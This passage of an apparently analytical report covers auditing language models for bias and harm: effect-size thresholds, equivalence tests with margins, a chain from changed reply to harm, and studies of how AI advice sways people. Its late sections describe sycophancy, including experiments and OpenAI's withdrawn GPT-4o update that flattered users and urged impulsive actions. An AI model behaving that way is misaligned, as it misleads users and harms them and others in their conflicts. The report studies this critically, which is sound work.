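This ambiguity affects the emotion study, in which some edits began with "Feeling" and others with "Out of". "Feeling joy" describes a mood during the act, while "Out of fear" gives a motive for it. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, perhaps because it shows that the narrator recognizes a wrong. Averaging these edits mixes changes that should not affect a judgment with changes that reasonably might.

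To decide whether an edit should affect a moral judgment, the auditor can ask whether someone could offer the changed feature as a reason. People can debate "It was worse because you meant to hurt her" as a reason, but not "It was worse because the question contained the word 'oppose'." A person's knowledge, intentions and abilities will usually pass this test, as will the harm done and any promises made. The auditor should classify each edit before seeing the results, and should do so for a specific moral question, because a motive can affect blame without affecting whether the act was wrong. When moral theories disagree about an edit, as they do about family ties, the auditor should report its effect separately and state which theories would justify it.

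A model can also be too stable. A model that called all 550 claims unfair would never change its verdict across the 27 versions, but it would be wrong about half of the claims. An audit therefore has to include edits that should change the verdict, as with difference awareness. Suppose model A changes its verdict after 80% of these relevant edits and 10% of irrelevant ones, while model B does so after 5% and 1%. If the auditor tests only irrelevant edits, model B looks ten times as stable, even though it keeps its verdict after 95% of the edits that should change it.

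Groups of claims like those about the dinner can also show whether a model changed its verdict for the better, because each claim has a label. Without labels, a small shift is hard to interpret. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less to added context than older ones do. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small reactions to emotion show robustness or a failure to notice relevant details.

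## The smallest difference that matters

Saim and Jiang found that GPT-5.1's moral ratings rose by 0.12 points after they added a positive emotion. The rise is almost certainly real, because they used over 4,600 stories. With only 50 stories, the same shift would have a p-value of about 0.29, and an auditor would report no significant change, even though the shift would matter just as much. A p-value depends on the number of stories as well as the size of the shift, so it can't show whether the shift is important.

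Cohen's labels for effect sizes (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) don't show which differences matter. *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest* notes Cohen's own warning that the terms depend on the field and the research method. If a chatbot omits a crisis line's number from 1% of its replies to one group and 2% of its replies to another, the difference is about 0.08 standard deviations, far below "small", but people in the second group are twice as likely to miss the number.

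Johnston, Thorlund and colleagues (2010) warn in *Improving the interpretation of quality of life evidence in meta-analyses* that the labels also depend on who is in the sample. A 2-point difference counts as small if the standard deviation of scores is 10, but as medium if it is 4. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combined four studies and called AI's advantage in empathy "large" because it was 1.02 standard deviations. That figure doesn't show whether patients would notice the difference or benefit from it.

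### Anchoring a score to something people care about

Medical researchers have the same problem with questionnaires about pain, mood and quality of life. They look for the *minimal important difference*, the smallest difference in a score that patients or another affected group would consider important. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) says that researchers planning a clinical trial have to choose a difference and justify its importance to people with a stake in the result, except when the outcome is death or another serious harm.

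The anchor method ties the score to a question whose answer is easier to interpret. Patients fill in a questionnaire before and after treatment, then say whether they feel the same, slightly better or much better. The average change among those who feel slightly better is the minimal important difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimeter line. They report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimeters.

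*Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) shows that the threshold depends heavily on the anchor. Studies that required a moderate or large improvement arrived at thresholds about 2.5 times as high as studies that counted a slight improvement as important. Thresholds can also differ between patients and clinicians, between mild and severe cases, and between getting better and getting worse. Many published values are unreliable. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of research on urinary incontinence, rated all 78 anchor-based values as low in credibility.

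To anchor an empathy score such as EPITOME, researchers could have people describe a real problem, read one reply and say how well understood they felt. They could then compare the average scores of replies that left people feeling "fairly" and "very" well understood. *Meaningful differences and changes for five Patient‐Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System domains* uses this kind of comparison for cancer patients. Comparing groups this way suits chatbots better than a before-and-after question, because a user normally sees only one of the two replies in a pair. In the cancer study, the anchor and the score had to have a correlation of at least 0.37, which an automated empathy score might not reach.

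Auditors can assess fairness by counting the decisions that change. This is more reliable than asking people how they feel, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the model would have treated someone else. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated people with typically Black names 0.047 points higher than people with typically White names. When the models made yes-or-no decisions about applicants, the success rate was only 0.2 percentage points lower for those with typically Black names. The rating gap was therefore not matched by a similar gap in those decisions, although it could matter more in a system that accepts only the few highest-rated applicants.

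For a moral rating, the natural anchor is what people do after reading the judgment. Researchers could randomly assign people to read replies that condemn a plan more or less strongly, then record how many abandon the plan. Until someone runs such an experiment, there is no good basis for deciding whether 0.12 points is negligible. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, also found no substantive basis for a threshold on its scales and used 0.10 standard deviations instead.

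### Half a standard deviation

Distribution methods take the threshold from the spread of the scores. The best-known rule sets it at half a standard deviation, which a review of 38 studies found to be close to most published minimal important differences. De Vet and colleagues reply that half a standard deviation is roughly the smallest difference people can perceive, so the rule measures what is detectable rather than what is important. Cook and colleagues say that trial planners should not use distribution methods at all.

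Researchers still use default thresholds, but they disagree on the value. *Health-related quality of life in rare bleeding disorders* uses half a standard deviation where no established value exists, while *Nurse-led intervention for improving quality of life of breast cancer patients* uses 0.30.

The rule is far too lenient for fairness. If a lender approves half of all applicants, the standard deviation of its decisions is 50 percentage points, and half of that is 25. A lender that approved 62% of men and 38% of women would pass. *Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases its threshold on how much other models' bias scores vary, so a biased model can pass because its competitors are equally biased.

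A threshold isn't justified just because it is stricter than a bad rule. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) allows a difference of 0.25 points between two audio systems on a five-point scale, and defends this as stricter than half a standard deviation, which would be 0.44 points. Neither number is based on evidence about how large a difference matters to listeners.

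Distribution methods do have a proper use, which is to check whether a score is precise enough. De Vet and colleagues give the smallest change that stands out from measurement error in one person's score:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − R)

R is the score's reliability, which is 1 if someone who hasn't changed always gets the same score. An auditor could estimate it for an empathy score by rescoring the same replies, and for a moral rating by asking about the same stories again. If the standard deviation is 0.6 and R is 0.8, one reply's score has to change by 0.74 points. The auditor can detect a much smaller shift by averaging over many pairs. A fairness gap is calculated for a group, so the auditor would need its standard error instead.

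### Asking a panel

Experts can also choose the threshold directly. For guidance on preventing hernias after bowel surgery, *Update Systematic Review, Meta-Analysis and GRADE Assessment of the Evidence* surveyed its panel anonymously and took the median answer, which was 50 per 1,000 patients for each of diagnosed hernias, hernia operations and serious complications. These outcomes are not equally bad, so the identical thresholds may partly reflect a preference for round numbers.

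Expert panels can set a threshold where no anchor exists. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) asked 57 memory researchers to set a smallest effect of interest for their own field, and most were able to do so with the materials provided. But even if experts agree on a threshold, the people affected may not accept it.

A panel on empathy should include people who have sought support, and it should read pairs of real replies, since few people have a sense of what 0.1 points on EPITOME means. A panel on fairness should include members of the groups that might lose out, and it should see differences as numbers of people affected, such as how many more applicants per thousand would be rejected. Moral ratings are the hardest case because the panelists may hold different moral theories. A median would hide their disagreement, so the panel should publish the range of its answers.

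### Patient ratings of empathy

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure is a widely used questionnaire in which patients rate a doctor on ten items, for a total score between 10 and 50. It does not appear to have an established minimal important difference.

Researchers who use CARE have had to choose their own threshold for a difference that matters. *Effect of physician attire on patient perceptions of empathy in Japan* (Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether white coats make doctors seem less empathic. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 2-point difference because they considered this a "small to moderate" effect size. Doctors averaged 37.67 in white coats and 38.60 in casual clothes (p = 0.162), and the researchers concluded that there was no difference overall.

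The trial's figures imply a 90% confidence interval from about −0.2 to just over 2.0 points, so it narrowly failed to rule out the difference its planners had wanted to detect.

*Enhancing doctor-patient relationships in community health care institutions* treats a rise of 0.13 as meaningful, based on its researchers' earlier work. If that refers to the average answer on the 1-to-5 scale, it equals 1.3 points on the total score. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* divides doctors at a score of 30, because higher scores mean that patients mostly answered "good" or better. That cutoff doesn't show how small a difference patients care about.

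Even an established smallest difference that matters for CARE would not apply to EPITOME, because patients use CARE to judge a whole consultation, while EPITOME scores the text of a single reply.

### Testing whether a shift is small enough

Once someone has chosen the smallest difference that matters, an *equivalence test* can show that a shift is smaller. The chosen value is called the *margin*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. One asks whether the shift is reliably above the negative margin and the other whether it is reliably below the positive one. With a margin of 0.05 and a large sample, both of these must exceed 1.645:

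(shift + 0.05) / standard error

(0.05 − shift) / standard error

For a shift of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the two test results are 7 and 3, so the shift is within the margin. The shift is also two standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant. An auditor can conclude that the shift exists but is negligible by the chosen standard. For a shift of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, the results are 3 and 0.33. The second test fails, and the shift is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The auditor has shown neither that a shift exists nor that it is small enough to ignore.

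Equivalently, the shift passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate.

| Shift | Standard error | 90% interval | Distinguishable from zero? | Compared with the margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | No | Smaller |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.036 | Yes | Smaller |
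| 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.009 to 0.089 | No | Undetermined |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.047 to 0.113 | Yes | Undetermined |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.064 to 0.096 | Yes | Larger |

The fourth row is easy to misread because the shift is significant and the estimate is above the margin, but the true shift could still be slightly below it. To show that a shift is large enough to matter, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely beyond the margin, as in the last row.

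To pass, the whole interval must fall inside the margin, not just the estimate. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether people value safeguards more when a hiring system makes more mistakes, with a margin of 0.05 fixed in advance. For human involvement, the estimate was −0.046, but the interval ran from −0.067 to −0.025, so it failed by extending past −0.05. The other four safeguards passed, though only two of them would have passed with a margin of 0.03.

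Equivalence tests also remove the advantage a developer gets from collecting little data. If the standard for a fair model is "no significant difference", a small audit helps the developer because it will probably find nothing. In an equivalence test, a small audit produces a wide interval and the model fails, although that failure is not evidence of unfairness. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) allows gaps of 2 percentage points in a detector's accuracy. With that limit, splitting a sample at random into halves of 1,280 could give an interval too wide to pass.

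### Where evaluators get their margins

Many evaluators claim equivalence without stating a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a model compressed to use less memory or computation performs as well as the original. None of the claims stated a numerical margin in advance.

Singh also shows why a margin on the average isn't enough. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on a set of math problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. An auditor who cares about individual users needs a separate margin for this flip rate. Singh calculates that a test for equivalence within 2 percentage points needs 2,730 problems to reach 80% power. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. By that formula, 2,730 problems would give only about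 60% power.

Some margins come from earlier findings. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities reported in a study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their rating gap of 0.047 points passed because the data ruled out gaps above 0.084, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.05. In rankings of job applicants, they ruled out a penalty as large as 0.067 positions, but the data for lending and triage were too imprecise to do the same. A passing result shows that the gap is smaller than the published one, which is useful for checking the earlier study, but it doesn't show that a gap of 0.08 points is acceptable. Vohra and Ravikiran warn readers not to treat their results as a fairness certificate.

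In one of Lakens's examples, an experiment with 21 people per group had reported that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. In a larger replication, the two groups' averages were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The replicators set their margin at the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens gives this as 0.384 points, although his other figures imply 0.43, and the groups are equivalent under either value. GPT-5.1's shift of 0.12 would also pass an equivalence test with this margin, but the margin is that wide only because the original experiment was small.

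Lakens suggests a similar rule for researchers with no better basis: use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. He acknowledges that this can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. In an audit of bias, the rule would let auditors with less data dismiss larger differences. With the eleven posts that Gabriel and colleagues used and a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin would be about 0.53 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

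Other evaluators compare the margin with a larger quantity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows differences of 5 percentage points within a group of eight models, on a measure it calls fidelity deviation, because the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points. That may be reasonable for choosing a model, but the larger gap doesn't show that a 5-point difference is harmless.

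*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) allows a 3% effect on decisions, partly because people who sort emergency patients disagree about roughly 5% of classifications. Those disagreements may affect all patients equally, but when a model consistently ranks one group as less urgent, its errors all disadvantage that group. The rate of human disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how much bias is tolerable.

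### Who chooses, and when

Cook and colleagues recommend choosing a difference that at least one group of stakeholders, and preferably more, considers important. They note that patients, clinicians, regulators and funders may disagree about what is important. A model's developer benefits from a wide margin, so the developer shouldn't choose it alone. For a chatbot that answers people in distress, people who have used such services and clinicians who treat them should help choose the margin. If they can't agree, the auditor can report the result for each group's margin.

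The auditor has to fix the margin before anyone sees the data, because any finished study will show equivalence if the margin is wide enough. The shift of 0.04 that is undetermined in the table would count as equivalent if the auditor chose a margin of 0.09 afterward. Even a small change in the margin can greatly affect the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 on a measure of prediction error, and all 10 were equivalent at 0.03.

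*When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of psychological research, found that researchers sometimes set the smallest effect that matters after collecting their data, and often didn't justify it adequately. After the results of *PRISM* (2026) were in, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points. The researchers reported the test with that margin but labeled it exploratory.

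An auditor without a defensible margin can report the smallest margin the data would support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, does this. Zhang and Yang report such bounds for their comparisons of judge models, and say that the bounds rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. One bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which they treat as inconclusive.

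It also helps to show how far the margin could move before the conclusion changed. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) counts a model as perceiving a speaker's tone if its sensitivity to tone is at least 10 percentage points, a level that nine of ten human listeners exceeded. Every model fell well below that level, and any threshold between 3.4 and 40.6 points would have given the same classification.

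### Does a margin permit unfairness?

If an auditor announces that gaps below 5 percentage points are negligible, a company might treat any smaller gap as permitted. People who believe it is always wrong to reject someone because of their race will also object that no number of such rejections is negligible.

Every finite test has a margin below which it can miss shifts, whether or not anyone states it. With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.6, a standard significance test reliably detects only shifts of about 0.17 or more. An auditor who then reports "no significant bias" has let smaller shifts through without saying so. A stated margin of 0.05 would be stricter, and others could dispute it.

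This reply answers only part of the objection. Auditors can't certify a shift of exactly zero, but that doesn't justify a company leaving a known shift in place. If developers find that one sentence in their instructions to the model lowers the ratings of applicants with foreign names by 0.02 points, they should remove it even though the shift is within the margin. The margin limits what the audit can conclude and doesn't affect the duty to fix a known cause.

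Lakens notes that a margin's two limits can also differ, so an auditor could allow a shift of 0.05 in favor of a group that has historically faced discrimination but only 0.02 against it. With a standard error of 0.01, a shift of 0.02 would then pass if it favored the group and fail if it went against it.

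## When a changed response harms someone

Whether a shift beyond the margin harmed anyone depends on what happened to the people who received the text or were described in it. This report uses the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which Hanna defends against two objections in *Harm*. Under this account, an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not happened.

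### Worse off than what?

Suppose a grieving user mentions her religion, and a chatbot sends her a useful reply that is less warm than the one it sends another user. Getting the reply helped her, because she is better off than if she had received no help. The effect of her religion on the reply may still have harmed her, if she is worse off than she would have been had the chatbot ignored her religion. The other user's reply matters only as evidence of what she would have received in that case. Paired responses are better evidence because they keep the rest of the message the same.

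In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that a situation raises a particular question and that only some alternatives are relevant to it. When the user is deciding whether to open the app, the relevant alternative is no reply, but when the developer is deciding whether to fix the model, it is the warmer reply.

A rival definition always compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It is a poor fit for audits because it would excuse almost any bias in a service that is better than no service. It does avoid some odd results of the standard definition, which implies that Batman harms Robin by not giving him a set of golf clubs, since Robin would be better off with them. *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) replies that the rival definition handles some such cases better but gives implausible results in similar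 ones.

The golf clubs example raises a real problem for auditors, because a chatbot always leaves out something that would have helped, and it seems wrong to call each omission a harm. The case is different if Robin has already paid for the clubs and a shop clerk withholds them. Leaving a crisis line's number out of a reply to a suicidal user is more like this second case, since users can reasonably expect the number.

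Suppose that replies to one group average 1.4 for warmth and replies to another average 1.3, and a developer closes the gap by lowering both to 1.2. The model passes a fairness test, but if warmth helps people, both groups are worse off on average. Philosophers call this levelling down. Some think equality has value in itself, but even on that view, no user has gained. An auditor can catch this by reporting each group's average as well as the gap. But when people compete for a fixed number of places, as job applicants do, lowering the scores of those the model overrates helps the applicants they would have displaced.

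A slight can do damage even if nobody notices it. If a chatbot gives a woman more hesitant career advice than it would give a man, she may not ask for a raise and so lose money without knowing why. If the slight changes neither what she does nor how she feels, she is worse off only if respectful treatment is part of a good life whether or not she knows about it. People disagree about that, and measurement can't settle it. Someone who thinks she suffered no harm can still hold that the company wronged her.

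### Three kinds of harm

A lost opportunity is a job, loan or hospital bed that a person would otherwise have had. To show that a model's bias kept someone from getting a job, an auditor has to know what would have happened to that person without the bias. That may depend on the other applicants, because they compete for the same job. To show that the loss was discriminatory, the auditor also has to compare how the model treated that person with how it treats people in other groups.

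A reply provides poorer service when it is less accurate, useful or kind. An auditor can often judge this without comparing the replies different people get. Advice to ignore chest pain is dangerous whoever receives it, and a model that gave it to everyone would harm people without being unfair. The auditor needs to compare replies across groups when the complaint is that one group gets worse advice than another.

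Demeaning portrayals can harm people who never use the chatbot. A story that presents an ethnic group as naturally dishonest demeans its members even if the model insults every other group too, so an auditor can judge it without comparing it to other stories. Some portrayals are demeaning only as a pattern. One story about a female nurse is harmless, but an auditor who compares many stories may find that the nurses are nearly always women and the surgeons nearly always men.

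### From a reply to a harm

For lost opportunities and most poor service, a changed response causes harm only if someone relies on it, a decision or state of mind changes for the worse as a result, and nothing corrects it.

| Link | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The response differs | Paired responses, a benign edit for comparison and a scorer whose errors are known |
| Someone relies on it | Records or follow-up reports of how often people act on such replies |
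| A decision or state of mind changes | An experiment that randomly assigns people to one version of the reply or the other |
| Nothing corrects it | A later check, after people have had time to reconsider, ask others or appeal |

Random assignment matters because people who follow advice differ from those who don't. If the people who follow it end up happier, that may be because they were more motivated to begin with.

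In an invented example, a user's dialect makes the advice worse in 4% of conversations. Three quarters of these users act on the advice, half of those who act would have chosen better with the unchanged reply, and later information corrects a third of the mistakes. The share of conversations that end in harm is then 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 1%. The last three rates have to be measured in the affected conversations, because an average over all conversations would mislead if people relied on the model most when they were desperate.

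A changed response can harm someone even if nobody chooses to rely on it. For example, software can reject applicants automatically based on the model's output, and reading a humiliating reply may be enough to harm the reader.

### How often people act on advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. The second figure suggests that many people say yes to this question whatever they talked about.

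People did not rely on the model less when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated scorer rated as having high or very high stakes. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The details that allow a model to treat users differently can also make those users more likely to act on what it says.

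On average, relying on the advice did not lead to lasting harm or benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. About 6% to 8% of people in every condition had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have made a group of people ill without changing the average.

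This is weak evidence about what happens when advice gets worse. The experiment did not compare good advice with bad, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Participants also self-reported whether they followed the advice.

People's reliance on a model can change as they learn more about it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% once its quality was evident. An estimate of reliance made a few years ago may therefore be too low today.

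### A recommendation or a flag

The best evidence that a biased output can change decisions about other people comes from an experiment on mental health emergencies. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in distress, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as Caucasian or African-American and whether it said that he was Muslim.

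Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw output from one of two versions of the language model GPT-2: an unbiased version, or one the researchers trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

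The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. The odds are the probability of calling divided by the probability of not calling, and a ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men.

| Participants | Man described as | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
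|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. That alone doesn't show that the wording made the difference, because a significant ratio can be close to a non-significant one. A direct comparison of the last two columns, based on the published intervals, shows a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance for religion (p ≈ 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts) but could be for race (p ≈ 0.25 and 0.07).

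Another analysis gives stronger evidence that wording has an effect. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among non-experts. A flag from the same model had no detectable effect, with odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.99. These differences between recommendations and flags are very unlikely to be due to chance.

An audit of the model alone would have found the same bias in both cases. How much harm that bias could do depended on a sentence in the interface, so an auditor should test the wording that users will see. Flags are not a complete remedy. *Owning Decisions* points out that descriptive systems don't give neutral information either, and clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (an odds ratio of 1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model because it called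 for the police unreasonably often, so a more moderate bias might have influenced them through flags too.

The experiment covers the middle of the chain, where a model's response affects a person's decision. The decisions were hypothetical, so no police were actually sent to a patient, and no supervisor could overrule the choice. The researchers also made the model heavily biased on purpose, so the results don't show how people would respond to a shift of a few percentage points.

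### Advice that changes moral judgments

One sentence of advice can greatly change how people judge a moral dilemma. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Of those who read advice in favor, 70% approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it.

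In the study published as *Justification optional*, removing ChatGPT's argument and leaving only its recommendation made no significant difference (77% and 23%). Attributing the advice to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT also made no significant difference.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how a shift in advice could affect people. If an edit to the prompt moved a model's advice from "don't" to "do" in a net 10% of conversations, and people responded as they did here, approval would rise by about 4 percentage points. But people might respond less to advice about their own lives, since few have firm views about trolley problems.

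Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. In their second study, 490 people judged a dilemma on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot and judged it again after reading the chatbot's advice. Selfish and altruistic advice moved their judgments about 24 points apart. People who had just seen the chatbot give useless advice on other questions trusted it less, but its advice moved them about as much.

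Their third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons given for advice matter. A bare recommendation to take the $300 moved judgments 7 points toward the selfish choice, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons, such as the possibility that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved judgments 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice that looks good enough. This suggests that users are a poor safeguard against small shifts, because they may reject a ridiculous reply, but slightly worse advice is still plausible enough to follow.

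Two other experiments measured whether such changes last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Right afterward, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their preference for rules and 0.98 in their preference for good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers without changing their general outlook.

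In a second experiment with 274 people, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots changed political views. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's preference for rules, lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 proposed policies, including legal abortion and mandatory vaccination. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. The estimates come from a mediation analysis, which assumes that nothing else explains the link between a person's moral leanings and policy views. The researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the leanings, so the evidence that leanings changed policy views is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed leanings.

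Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 people, mostly young adults. Participants rated how immoral acts were on a 9-point scale, and a chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, which could be mistaken for persuasion in both directions. The control ratings are a poor check for this drift because they started near the middle, at about 5.6. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out.

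A changed moral judgment isn't a harm in itself. If a chatbot persuades someone to keep a promise, that person may be no worse off, and others may benefit. If it persuades the seller to break the promise about the laptop, the seller gains $100 and the uncle loses his bargain. An audit that measures only user satisfaction would miss the uncle's loss, because he isn't the user.

### Agreeing with the user

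In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, affects users' conflicts with others. The first version of the paper (2025) reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people, and the estimates from those two are the same in both versions.

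In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Effect on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
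|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still well beyond what chance would explain. Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone reconciled.

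People's judgments depended on whether the reply endorsed the user's behavior. Telling them the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence. Making the reply sound warm and human instead of neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on their judgments. A shift in warmth is therefore weak evidence of this kind of harm unless endorsement rises with it, as it may in models trained to be warm.

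Whether the sycophantic replies made anyone worse off depends on what they are compared with. Each experiment compared an endorsing reply with a critical one and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from sycophancy making people more stubborn and how much came from criticism making them more willing to apologize. A user who would otherwise have asked nobody might be no worse off after a sycophantic reply.

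The real conflicts are also harder to interpret because no outside panel judged who was at fault. Some participants may have owed no apology, and for them a critical chatbot could have been the harmful one. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but participants had no real relationships at stake in them.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. User ratings are therefore a poor test of harm, because they can improve while the advice gets worse.

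### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

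Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

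A larger trial might not have caught the problem. If users prefer replies that agree with them, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adding more users would only have made the company more confident that the update was an improvement. The company could instead have sent the old and new versions the same messages from people who were angry, mistaken or planning something rash, and counted how often each version endorsed what the person said or planned.

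The case is good evidence for the first link in the chain. OpenAI says that the new version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges risks to mental health. But its account doesn't include how many people acted on such replies or what happened to them. A withdrawal shows that a company judged a change unacceptable, but the reason might be harm, complaints or embarrassment. The quick reversal limited how many people saw the replies, but it could not undo any resignation or breakup that had already happened.

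OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when user trials look good. Trials could also provide evidence about the later links between a changed response and harm. They already split users between an old and a new version, so a company could ask a consenting sample from each group whether they had acted on the model's advice and, some weeks later, whether they regretted it.

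## Small shifts repeated over many people

If a user's name makes a chatbot's advice to her slightly worse, the effect on her life is probably negligible. But popular chatbots send enormous numbers of replies, so a shift that hardly matters in one conversation might matter a great deal overall. This argument from scale has four premises:

1. The shift is systematic, meaning that it usually disadvantages the same group.
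2. It happens to the same people repeatedly, or it reaches very many people.
3. Its effects add up and nothing corrects them.
4. The total matters morally.

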